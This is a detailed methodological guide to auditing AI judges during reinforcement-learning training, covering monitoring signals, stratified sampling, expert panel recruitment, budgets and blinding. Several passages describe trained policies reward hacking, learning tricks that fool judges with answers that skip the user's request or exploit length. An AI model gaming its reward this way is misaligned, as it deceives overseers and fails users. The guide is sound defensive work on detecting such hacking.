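The later audits should come at fixed intervals whether or not anything looks wrong. The right interval depends on how much training the developer is willing to discard. If the panel audits every 150 steps and the run completes another 50 while the panel grades, a problem that starts just after one audit can go unreported for about 200 steps. The developer may have to discard all of that training when returning to the last checkpoint that passed. A developer who can't accept that loss needs to audit more often, speed up the grading, or pause the run while the panel works.

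Between these audits, the auditor can track cheaper signals. The most direct is the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger AI judge on the same answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured this gap every 20 steps on 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. The stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, so it was affordable for periodic checks but not for scoring every answer in training. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

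The auditor should react to changes in the gap, not its size, because a fixed difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

Measuring a judge's errors as a share of harmful answers can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 early answers include 100 harmful ones and a safety judge passes 20 of them. Later, 1,000 answers include only 20 harmful ones and the judge passes 10. The share it misses has risen from 20% to 50%, but the number it passes has halved. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, often saw this pattern when they trained policies with a commercial safety judge, and they decide whether to continue training based on the number. If the 95% interval for the change in harmful answers passed lies entirely below zero, training continues. If it lies entirely above zero, the judge or the form of the reward has to change. If it includes zero, human annotators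 decide. They also step in if a second reference judge shows a clear rise.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and then calculated how probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubric rewards, the probabilities with and without the rubric converge. In all four of their runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the point where the reference panel's score peaked. With the weak judges, it stopped improving in the middle of training. A serious limit is that the measure can't show when the rubric itself is at fault. With the strong medical judge, it kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel models, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained policy.

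An AI agent can also search the training logs for new habits in the policy's answers. Wang and colleagues' agent found the hacking in all six CHERRL runs that had any, for about five cents a run. On average, its estimates of when the hacking began fell within two steps of the range that the different thresholds gave. A simpler monitor that looked at isolated samples missed three of the six. The agent worked on finished runs, each with one planted bias, so it is still unproven as a live monitor.

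Any of these signals can trigger an extra panel audit. A change to the judge, the rubric or the mix of prompts should also trigger one. Commercial judges get new versions, and after one update Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test answers for 14 cents. The two versions agreed on at least 98% of the answers in each data set, and the new one had almost the same weakness, with 29 confident misses compared with the old one's 30. A sudden improvement should trigger an audit too. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the clearest sign of trouble was a steep rise in the stronger judge's score.

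After an alarm, the auditor needs to find out when the problem began to know which checkpoint is safe. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the suspicious habit at widely spaced checkpoints, finding the stretch where it rises, and then examining that stretch closely. An agent that mainly compared the first and last checkpoints dated the start of one habit to step 631, when it was near step 116. This search only works if the developer has saved the checkpoints and a sample of scored answers from each stage.

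### Why AI triage needs a random slice beside it

Auditors can have a stronger AI judge review every answer and send the panel only those on which it disagrees with the training judge. This uses expert time well as long as the two judges make different mistakes.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies trained with the better reasoning judges rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply. The researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies and found that all of them used the same trick. The answers didn't do what the user had asked, but were written in a way that led the judge to score them highly. GPT-OSS-120B kept giving high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The policy also beat its baseline about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test,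 with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

This policy learned to exploit a small judge that imitated GPT-OSS-120B. The same trick also earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, although the policy had not been trained against either. An audit that relied on disagreement between those two judges would have sent few of these answers to the panel, even though a person could have spotted the problem by reading them.

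Different judges' ordinary mistakes also overlap. Before training, Lee and colleagues looked at 30 harmful answers that their safety judge had confidently passed. Another safety classifier missed 15 of them, but would have missed only about 3 if the two made errors independently. In a later audit, human annotators found 10 harmful answers that the judge had confidently passed during training. The researchers gave these to other AI judges, including some of the most capable models available, and none caught more than one.

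The auditor should therefore reserve part of every panel audit for answers drawn at random, including answers that every AI judge rates as fine. Unless experts grade some of the answers the triage clears, nobody knows how many overrated answers it missed, and that number grows if the policy learns to write answers that both judges overrate. The next section covers sample size.

### Which outputs to choose

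A random sample is the simplest design and the easiest to interpret, because its error rate directly estimates the error rate in the run. But it is inefficient at finding rare problems. If 0.5% of answers give a dose for a child, a random sample of 300 will contain one or two of them on average. Answers in which an error could injure someone therefore need their own category, which the auditor samples far more heavily than its share of the run.

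The panel should see a larger share of high-scoring answers, because training reinforces them and weak judges mostly err by giving too much credit. At step 600 of the medical run by Yang and colleagues, the training judge credited 41.5% of criteria against the stronger judge's view and rejected only 2.5% against it. Late in a run, however, almost every answer may have a top score, so the score no longer helps choose which answers to audit. Auditing only high scorers also misses good answers that the judge has marked down, so a smaller number of low scorers should go to the panel as well.

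The best place to look for recently learned errors is among the newly credited criteria used to calculate the exploitation rate, if the developer has saved the judge's marks from the previous checkpoint.

Disagreements between AI judges are easy to collect but include many false alarms. Lee and colleagues had people check late answers that the safety judge had passed but a second judge had flagged, and only 13.3% were harmful. A panel that saw only these disagreements would waste much of its time.

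Hard prompts carry more risk than easy ones. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and the GRPO formula may explain why. At the start of training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. A wrongly accepted answer to a hard problem is often the only success in its group, so it gets a larger advantage. The advantage was 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, so the same mistake by the judge pushed the policy more than twice as hard.

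Part of the sample should use the same prompts at every checkpoint. Otherwise, a rise in errors might only mean that the new prompts were harder. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an annotator compared the untrained and trained policies' answers to the same 100 reserved prompts, preferring the trained policy on 72 and the untrained one on 6, with 13 ties and 9 unsure.

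Repeating prompts also makes changes easier to detect. Suppose the panel grades 200 answers at each of two checkpoints and finds that the judge overrated 10% at the first and 16% at the second. With different prompts, the standard error of the 6-point rise, which is the typical size of its chance error, is about 3.3 points. With the same prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between errors at the two checkpoints, the standard error falls to 2.4 points. The developer must keep the repeated prompts out of training, and the auditor should add new ones each time in case the policy develops a habit that the repeated ones don't reveal.

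### From an uneven sample to an error rate

An audit that combines these choices will contain too many suspicious answers to represent the run. The auditor can correct for this by dividing all the outputs into groups, called strata, before sampling. Every output must belong to exactly one stratum, and the draw within each stratum must be random.

In this invented example, the run has produced 10,000 outputs since the last audit. An output counts as overrated if the judge's score exceeds the panel's by more than a margin fixed in the plan.

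| Stratum | Outputs | Share of all outputs | Audited | Overrated | Rate in stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a stronger AI judge gives a much lower score | 1,000 | 10% | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| B: high score, no such disagreement | 5,000 | 50% | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| C: everything else | 4,000 | 40% | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | 300 | 45 | |

The raw rate is 45 out of 300, or 15%. It is too high as an estimate for the run, because stratum A supplies 40% of the sample but only 10% of the outputs. To correct it, the auditor multiplies the rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of all outputs and adds the results:

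$$0.10 \times 0.25 + 0.50 \times 0.10 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

The weighted estimate is 9.5%, or about 950 overrated outputs. Each audited output in stratum A stands for about 8 outputs, each one in B for about 42, and each one in C for about 67. Strata B and C together contribute 7 of the 9.5 points. If the panel had graded only the outputs that the stronger judge flagged, it would have missed most of the overrated outputs.

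Weighting each stratum by its size can make a large difference in real audits. Lyu and colleagues compared an automatic checker with a hand audit of 200 answers, and the two agreed on 195, or 97.5%. Weighting raised the agreement to 99.7%. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spread its expert checks evenly over the judge's score levels, so it warns that its unweighted figures describe only the sample.

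The next step is to work out how far chance could have moved the estimate. In each stratum, the auditor multiplies the rate $p_h$ by $1 - p_h$ and divides by the number audited, $n_h$. This gives the variance of the stratum's rate. The auditor multiplies it by the square of the stratum's share, $W_h$, adds up the three results and takes the square root:

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}} = \sqrt{0.0000156 + 0.0001875 + 0.0001267} \approx 0.018$$

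The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so an approximate 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from 5.9% to 13.1%. The uncorrected 15% lies outside it.

Most of the uncertainty comes from stratum B, which is large and has a moderate error rate, and very little comes from stratum A. A simple random sample of 300 would have given a slightly smaller standard error, about 1.7 points, but it would have included only seven or eight overrated outputs from stratum A, compared with the 30 this audit found. The auditor gave up a little precision in the overall rate to get many more examples of the judge's mistakes.

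If only the overall rate mattered, the best split would follow Neyman allocation, which gives more of the audit to strata that are large and have mixed results. Here it would assign roughly 45, 160 and 95 outputs to the three strata and lower the standard error to 1.6 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that nobody can apply the rule exactly, because it depends on error rates that are unknown until the audit is done. The rates from the previous audit are a reasonable substitute.

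Some methods use the AI judge's outputs to predict where experts are needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns fewer human reviews to strata where the AI judge has predicted human ratings well. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) estimates from the judge's outputs how much the human grades will vary, and in one case near-perfect scores cut a quota from 25 labels to 5. These methods can save money when the judge's behaviour is stable, but they are risky during training because a policy that has learned to fool the judge also gets near-perfect scores. A minimum quota of human reviews for every stratum limits the damage.

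The standard-error formula can also understate uncertainty. If the panel had found no overrated outputs among the 60 from stratum C, the formula would have treated that stratum's rate as exactly zero. But finding none in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would add 2 points to the overall figure.

The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent, but several answers to one prompt are not, because a judge that misjudges one of them will often misjudge the others. Lee and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole prompts. They drew prompts at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, recalculated the result, and did this 2,000 times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty with the clustering included. An auditor who sends the panel groups of answers to the same prompt, as the audit of the judge's rankings requires, should do the same within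 each stratum.

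## Recruiting the panel and setting its size and budget

The panel needs expertise in the specific topics the sampled answers cover, as well as in the broader field. A few hundred medical answers can include a child's antibiotic dose and a plan for coming off an antidepressant, and few physicians could grade both well. The number of graders and their cost depend on how long it takes to read an answer carefully and how precise the result has to be.

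### Who counts as a specialist

A licence is easy to check and is a sensible minimum in medicine and law, but the holder may have earned it decades ago or never worked in the area an answer deals with. A better test is whether the person would handle this kind of question in their current job, in the same country.

The best grader doesn't always have the most senior title. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a study of AI-drafted replies to patients, four primary care nurses who work daily in the patient portal wrote one of the two sets of reference replies. They would grade such replies better than most surgeons would.

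Jurisdiction matters most in law, where a correct answer in Seoul may be wrong in Shanghai, but it also matters in medicine. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) based their criteria mainly on Chinese guidelines and caution that answers relying on equivalent international guidance may have lost credit. A panel from another health system would probably have marked some of those answers differently.

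Guidelines and statutes change. Zhao and colleagues link each medical criterion to a particular version of its source, so they can tell which criteria to recheck when a source is revised. A physician who stopped practising before the revision may still grade by the old version. The auditor should therefore ask candidates when they last did this work regularly, as well as how many years they have done it.

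How specialized the panelists must be depends on what they are asked. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin et al., 2026) had 11 clinicians review tasks from 21 subspecialties. Eight of them worked in internal medicine, of whom seven listed no subspecialty and one listed hospital medicine. The paper justifies this by noting that a board-certified subspecialist had already answered each underlying case. The panel only had to confirm that the task reflected that answer and introduced no danger to the patient.

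The same reasoning applies to an audit. A general physician can tell whether an answer states the dose that a criterion names, but only a children's kidney specialist can say whether that dose is right for a child with kidney failure. The panelists who check how the judge applies the rubric can therefore be less specialized than those who check the rubric itself.

Before recruiting, the auditor can sort the sample by field and count the answers in each. Suppose 30 answers concern pregnancy. They need two obstetricians to grade them and a third to settle disagreements, though at ten minutes a reading the work takes only about 11 hours in total. If the auditor can find only one obstetrician, those answers get a single grade, and the auditor should state this in the results. If the auditor can't find any, it is better to leave the answers out and report that the audit doesn't cover pregnancy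 than to give them to a dermatologist.

### Conflicts of interest

An expert who helped write the rubric is unlikely to notice what it omits. Zhao and colleagues had three chief physicians, a senior rank, check the AI grader, and none had helped develop the rubrics. In the QEDBench study of mathematical proofs, Gonzalez and colleagues instead had their experts refine AI-drafted rubrics until the rubrics matched the experts' own grading. Such a panel can test whether a judge applies the rubric but can't independently assess the rubric itself.

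Specialists should declare financial ties before they see any answers. These include employment by the developer or a competitor, shares in either, and paid work on the policy's training data. Zhao and colleagues also asked their physicians about ties to organisations that write guidelines. A physician who worked on one guideline may mark down an answer that follows another. In their study, anyone with a direct conflict took no part in the final decision on the affected criterion. This rule keeps scarce experts available for the other criteria, but it is too weak for the developer's employees, who have an interest in every answer.

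The developer usually pays the panel, which creates a conflict of interest. Paying a fixed rate regardless of the findings reduces the pressure to report favorable results, and so does having someone outside the training team recruit the panel. Personal ties are harder to remove. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues recruited through institutional networks at Stanford, where they work. This is a practical way to find busy physicians quickly, but some may hesitate to fail a colleague's project.

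An AI model can have a similar conflict. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the QEDBench rubrics, then served as one of the judges and matched the experts across the widest range of fields. Gonzalez and colleagues checked whether judges favoured proofs by models from their own family and found almost no effect, but this doesn't show whether a judge has an advantage on rubrics it drafted.

### A panel of mathematicians

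QEDBench shows how much work it takes to match graders closely to outputs. Gonzalez and colleagues collected 272 late-undergraduate and early-graduate problems in ten areas of mathematics and theoretical computer science. Five AI models attempted each problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. The 48 graders were each matched to problems in their own research area, and their training ranged from doctoral courses to a completed doctorate.

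The graders scored each proof on a six-step scale from 0 to 1, justified the score in writing and marked where the errors were. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, which allowed for a small oversight such as an unexplained fact or an omitted minor case. A proof with an isolated but real error scored 0.75 and failed. Graders therefore had to know which steps their field allows an author to leave out. Even with 48 graders on the panel, two experts graded each problem only "whenever possible". A third settled disagreements.

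The 1,000 hours of grading covered 1,360 proofs (five for each of 272 problems), or about 44 minutes of expert time per proof. If two people read every proof, each spent about 22 minutes on it. These estimates are rough because the 1,000 hours is a minimum and may include time spent refining the rubrics. The average grader contributed about 21 hours.

Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient of the seven AI judges, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. It passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers consider the strongest judge, still passed 38.0% of those.

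DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts' rate, but in large part because its errors cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed, which is about 13 wrong passes and 8 wrong failures in every 100 proofs.

DeepSeek-V3's errors also depended on the field. Compared with the experts, it gave 0.20 points too much in its most lenient area and 0.14 too little in complex analysis. The researchers suggest that experts in complex analysis accept routine steps without a written derivation, while the AI judges require one. An auditor who had recruited only experts in complex analysis would have concluded that this judge was too strict.

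Some of the measured leniency may come from a difference in standards. The experts were supposed to grade logical soundness, but they often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 points when a model used an advanced theorem to avoid deriving a central step. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge, a rubric that penalised such shortcuts, its correlation with the experts fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67.

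### Two panels of lawyers

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a data set in which AI models predict how Korean courts will decide civil and administrative cases. The researchers hired seven licensed Korean lawyers and split them into two groups that were not allowed to communicate. Both groups marked the same 44 AI answers, covering 300 legal issues. For each issue, a lawyer recorded whether the answer raised it and whether the answer reached the court's conclusion.

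The two groups' scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 out of 1. The groups were kept apart, so the agreement didn't come from lawyers in one group discussing the answers with lawyers in the other.

The lawyers earned about $187 an hour and worked 12.78 hours in total, for about $2,400. If one lawyer from each group marked each answer, there were 88 readings, each costing about $27 and taking just under nine minutes, or about 77 seconds per issue. That pace is plausible because the lawyers had the court's conclusions and didn't have to judge the overall quality of an answer. The high agreement therefore applies to a narrow task. The task still called for lawyers, though. An AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave more credit than they did, often because it treated similar legal concepts as the same.

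Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid far less in *LEXRUBRIC*. Their benchmark of Chinese legal questions averages 19 criteria per question. To check the AI judge, they had three legal experts score six models' answers to 50 questions. They put the cost at about $1.50 per question per expert, or $221 in all.

If each expert marked all six answers to a question on 19 criteria, they made about 114 marks for $1.50, or just over a cent per mark. At the Korean lawyers' rate, $1.50 would pay for 29 seconds of work. Even at $20 an hour, it would pay for only four and a half minutes, or 45 seconds to read and mark each answer. Either the experts worked very quickly or they earned much less than a practising lawyer would charge. The same project paid each expert between $44.10 and $73.50 per question to write a reference answer and rubric.

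A quick reading may show whether an answer cites a particular article of the civil code, but it is unlikely to show that the article doesn't apply to the facts. The AI judge and the experts agreed on 79.4% of the marks (kappa 0.589), but hurried experts would lower agreement just as a careless judge would. An auditor who pays by the item should record how long each reading takes, because they can't tell the two causes apart without the times.

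### What physicians' time costs

Most published figures for physicians are for writing or reviewing material, which takes a different amount of time from marking an answer. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, planned 30 minutes for a physician to prepare each case and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers. The physicians received about 860,000 yen for roughly 80 hours, or around $70 an hour at 150 yen to the dollar. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* values its clinicians' time at $100 an hour.

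| Source | Work | Time per item | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, On and colleagues | a lawyer marks about seven issues in an answer | about 9 minutes | $187 |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | a mathematician grades a proof | about 22 to 44 minutes | – |
| *JHealthBench-L* | a physician reviews an adapted case | 15 minutes (planned) | about $70 |
| Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues | a clinician reviews a task and its patient record | about 20 minutes | – |
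| *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | a clinician writes a rubric | about 18 minutes | $100 |
| *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* | a clinician writes a reply to a patient | 6 minutes (estimated) | $50 |

Ten minutes is a reasonable first guess for the time it takes to grade a medical answer of ordinary length against about ten criteria. A pilot with 20 or 30 answers will give a better estimate. Pay rates vary by country and specialty, and a developer who needs cardiologists at short notice should expect to pay more than the table's rates for physicians.

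### A worked budget

Suppose the auditor expects the judge to be wrong on about 10% of outputs and wants to know the rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For a simple random sample, the number of outputs is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

where $p$ is the expected error rate and $d$ is the margin. A stratified sample needs somewhat more or fewer, depending on how the auditor divides it.

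Two graders read every output, and a third reads the one in five on which they disagree. That makes 768 + 77 = 845 readings. At ten minutes each they take about 141 hours, and at an assumed $200 an hour they cost about $28,000. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Plan | Outputs | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 384 | 141 | $28,000 |
| Margin of 6 points | 96 | 35 | $7,000 |
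| Margin of 1.5 points | 1,537 | 564 | $113,000 |
| 30 minutes per reading | 384 | 422 | $84,000 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the cost, so the auditor shouldn't ask for more precision than the decision requires. If the developer will replace the judge only when its error rate exceeds 20%, and the true rate is near 10%, a margin of 6 points is enough. If the true rate is 17%, even a margin of 3 points leaves it unclear whether the rate exceeds 20%. The auditor can use the baseline audit's first estimate of the rate to set the size of later audits. Five full-size audits in one training run would cost about $141,000, not including the cost of training and coordinating the graders.

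Scheduling can limit an audit more than budget does. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, 20 clinicians worked 919 hours over five months, or about two hours a week each. At that pace, 20 clinicians would need more than three weeks for a 141-hour audit, and training would have changed the policy by then. A developer who wants results within a week has to recruit about 70 clinicians or book time in advance, for instance 12 hours from each of 12 physicians.

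### More outputs or more graders

The same 845 readings could cover 845 outputs with one grader each. If graders never made mistakes, this would be the better plan, because a second reading of the same output would add nothing.

But graders who disagree on one output in five make quite a few mistakes. Suppose each grade is simply right or wrong, and the two graders are equally reliable and make independent errors. Each must then be wrong on about 11.3% of outputs, because 2 × 0.113 × 0.887 = 0.20. Now suppose that the judge's true error rate is 10% and that its errors are independent of the graders'. With one grader per output, the audit would find a rate of

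$$0.10 \times 0.887 + 0.90 \times 0.113 \approx 0.19$$

The first term is the judge's errors that the grader recognises. The second, larger term is correct judgments that the grader wrongly disputes. If a third grader settles disagreements, the reference label is wrong on only about 3.5% of outputs, and the measured rate falls to about 13%.

| Design with 845 readings | Outputs | Error rate the audit would find | Margin |
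|---|---|---|---|
| One grader per output | 845 | 19.0% | ±2.6 points |
| Two graders, and a third if they disagree | 384 | 12.8% | ±3.3 points |

The larger sample gives a narrower margin of error around an estimate that is much too high. The smaller sample is still biased, but its wider margin includes the true rate.

If the graders disagreed on only 2% of outputs, each would be wrong on about 1%, and a single grader would find a rate of about 10.8%. The money would then be better spent on more outputs than on extra graders. A pilot in which two people grade the same 50 outputs shows roughly which case applies. Grading without a rubric will usually need the extra graders, because physicians disagree more without one. Some disagreements are differences of professional opinion, which the calculation would wrongly treat as mistakes.

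Researchers who want labels they can reuse often pay for more readings. Zhao and colleagues had three physicians mark every answer and took the majority verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of AI graders, uses a HealthBench sample of 200 answers, each marked by two to five physicians, with 866 labels in all. Having three experts read every output also shows how often all three agree. But if the mark is yes or no, the majority verdict is the same when the third expert reads only the outputs on which the first two disagree, without seeing their marks. If they disagree on one output in five, this takes 2.2 readings per output instead of 3 and saves more than a quarter of the cost.

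### Why 1,000 marks can be worth 357

When the panel marks single criteria, the sample looks much larger than it is. A hundred answers with ten criteria each yield 1,000 marks, but the judge's errors on one answer tend to occur together. A fluent, vague answer may earn several wrong credits at once, while a blunt one earns none. This is the same clustering as among answers to one prompt, and an approximate correction is

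$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{1{,}000}{1+9\times 0.2} \approx 357$$

where $n$ is the number of marks, $m$ is the number per answer and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same answer. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 1,000 marks carry as much information as 357 independent ones. For an error rate of 10%, the margin is therefore 3.1 points, and an auditor who ignored the clustering would report 1.9.

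Marking more criteria per answer soon adds little. One answer can never be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent marks, which is five in this example, however many criteria the panel marks. Fifty answers with 20 criteria each also yield 1,000 marks, but they are worth only 208 independent marks.

Marking one more criterion is still cheaper than reading another answer. If reading takes $r$ minutes and each mark takes $t$, the most efficient number of criteria per answer is

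$$m = \sqrt{\frac{r}{t}\times\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If reading takes five minutes and each mark takes half a minute, marking about six criteria per answer is most efficient. Ten is nearly as efficient, but marking all 26 in a long medical rubric would cost about 55% more for the same precision. The panel can mark a random selection of the criteria, provided the auditor doesn't need a complete score for each answer.

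Because of the clustering, matching 384 independent marks takes about 1,075 marks, or 108 answers with ten criteria each. That is far fewer than 384 answers, but the sample measures errors on criteria and doesn't show whether the judge's total scores are right. If two graders disagree on 20% of criteria and the disagreements are independent, 89% of ten-criterion answers will contain at least one disagreement, so the third grader has to read nearly every answer to settle about two marks in each. With the reading and marking times above, the audit takes about 46 hours and costs about $9,000.

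For *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of answers about pancreatic cancer, two oncology fellows marked 424 criteria on 40 questions. If the correlation were again 0.2, the correction would reduce those to about 145 independent marks. The correlation varies between data sets, so the auditor can estimate it from a pilot or avoid needing it by resampling whole answers. Zhao and colleagues resampled whole answers, using 1,296 marks on 159 answers, and got a 95% interval of 0.915 to 0.945 for the AI grader's macro-F1 of 0.930. This interval accounts for variation in which answers were sampled, but not in which three physicians were chosen.

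## Blinding the panel and running the grading

An audit compares two opinions of the same answer, and the comparison means little if one has influenced the other. Panelists should therefore see everything they need to grade an answer, but nothing about where it came from or what anyone else thought of it.

### What to hide

The judge's score and explanation are the most important things to hide, because a physician who has seen a score will sometimes defer to it. Suppose physicians grading blind would reject 20% of the judge's scores, but would accept a quarter of those if they saw the scores first. The audit would then report an error rate of 15%, and auditors couldn't detect the missing 5 points from the data. An explanation is even more persuasive than a score alone. A physician who reads "The answer advises tailoring the dose to the patient, so it meets the dosing criterion" might agree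 without noticing that the answer never names a dose.

Panelists also shouldn't know:

- which checkpoint an answer came from, since they may expect later answers to be better or search them harder for tricks
- which model wrote it, since they may have opinions about that model
- how other panelists graded it, since two matching marks are good evidence only if neither panelist followed the other
- why the auditor chose it, since "a stronger AI judge disagreed with the score" gives away much of the score
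- what the auditor expects to find, since physicians who hear that the judge rewards padding will look for padding

The auditor can truthfully tell the panel that they are grading AI-written answers and explain the rest afterwards.

The auditor gives each answer a random code and leaves the key with someone who has no contact with the panel. Model names can also appear in file names and in the answers themselves, where a script can mask them. The person who answers panelists' questions should work from the codes too, because someone who knows which model wrote an answer can give a hint just by saying "have another look at that one."

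Some experts can't grade blind because they know too much about the task. For *BenGER*, the benchmark of German legal reasoning, three blind reviewers and the task's writer graded each solution. *BenGER* excludes the writers' grades from its reviewer agreement figures because the writers knew which solution they had intended.

### Choosing a grading format

Panelists can mark each rubric criterion, give an overall rating, or compare two answers side by side. Criterion marks are suited to auditing the judge, and comparisons to auditing the rubric. An overall rating can show whether an answer is good enough to use, but one physician may give a 5 out of 7 to an answer that another would give a 4. Comparisons avoid that problem, but they can't show whether either answer is safe.

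*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric marking with side-by-side comparison. The 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or a checklist for closing a share purchase, came from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for each task at three levels of quality, by asking for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" analysis, precision, completeness and so on. The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer either scored three of these documents with an expert-written rubric or compared three in pairs, alternating between the two formats from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

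| | Rubric marking | Side-by-side comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the higher-level document came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation between the pooled ranking and the intended one | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

With rubrics, the lawyers did little better than chance at putting two documents in the intended order. Comparisons worked better and took less than half the time.

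The correlation of 0.91 makes comparisons look more reliable than they would be in most audits, because it pools about 17 judgments for each pair of quality levels on each task. If each judgment is right 67% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, but a majority of three is right only about 75% of the time. An auditor with only two or three physicians per pair should plan around the 67% accuracy of a single judgment.

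The weak result for rubrics may also be partly due to these particular rubrics. In about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons, documents of different quality levels earned the same points. In a sample of five rubrics, most items related to the qualities the researchers had varied, but mainly to completeness.

### The pull of length

A more serious problem for auditors is that the lawyers may have been responding to length. The higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. To separate the effect of length from that of level, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept each "excellent" document and had the model rewrite the lower-level one to be the longer of the two. The lawyers had preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of the original pairs, but in only 43.7% of the new ones.

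Yang, Chen and colleagues estimate how much of the original preference was due to length with a simple model. Let $l$ be the effect of length and $q$ the effect of everything else. Making the other document longer reverses the sign of $l$ and leaves $q$ alone:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + q + l \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + q - l$$

Solving the two equations gives $l = 0.133$ and $q = 0.070$. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' original preference above chance. This isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer legal document may contain more useful analysis, and the rewriting may have changed more than the length. The 95% interval for $q$ is wide, from 0.007 to 0.132.

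The lawyers spent about six minutes on three legal documents, which suggests that some of them were taking shortcuts. Each document appeared in two of the three comparisons, so the later comparisons needed less reading, but six minutes is still quick.

Training against a judge can also favour long answers, as it did in the medical run described earlier. If physicians comparing answers quickly also lean towards the longer one, they will agree with the judge for a bad reason, and the audit will miss the problem. Comparisons are still the best format for checking the rubric, but panelists need enough time to read both answers and should have to explain their choice. The auditor should report results separately for pairs where the judge scored the longer answer higher and pairs where it scored the shorter one higher.

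Yang, Chen and colleagues didn't allow ties, and told lawyers who saw no difference to go with their slight preference. Forcing a choice extracts the most information for a ranking, but an audit should allow ties. If two answers are equally good, a judge that scores them equally is right, and the panel's forced choice would count as evidence against it.

### When style reveals the policy

Removing a model's name doesn't hide its writing style. A trained policy may write longer answers, use more headings, or end every answer with the same friendly phrase. A physician who grades 60 answers will notice that some of them sound alike, and may start grading those as a group instead of judging each on its merits.

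The best time to look for such cues is before grading starts. Yang, Chen and colleagues tried to predict which document a lawyer would prefer from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length, headings and list items. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.67. An auditor can use the same features to try to tell the trained policy's answers from the untrained policy's. If a simple program can separate them almost perfectly, an attentive physician may also be able to.

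The other test is to ask the panelists. Once they have submitted all their grades, they learn that some answers came from before training and some from after, and guess which is which for a sample containing equal numbers of both. Asking earlier would set them looking for clues. Suppose 15 physicians each guess for 20 answers and 180 of the 300 guesses are right. That is 60%, and the standard error of a pure guess is 2.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because one physician's guesses are not independent of each other.)

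Physicians can score high without recognising the policy's style, because they may assume that training improves answers and guess that the better ones came later. If training did improve the answers, those guesses will mostly be right. The auditor should therefore ask what prompted each guess and look separately at answers that received the same grade. If physicians can still sort those correctly and mention the length or a stock phrase, they recognised the style.

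Recognizing an answer's source is less useful to graders when the answers come from more sources. The *BenGER* reviewers graded solutions by unaided people, by people working with AI and by AI models alone. In an audit, answers from several checkpoints and one or two unrelated models serve the same purpose, though every extra answer takes expert time. Choosing pairs of similar length may help less than expected. In *JudgmentBench*, the lawyers preferred the higher-level document about as often when the difference in length was small as when it was large. This could mean that they noticed which document was longer more than how much longer it was.

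### Whether to normalise style

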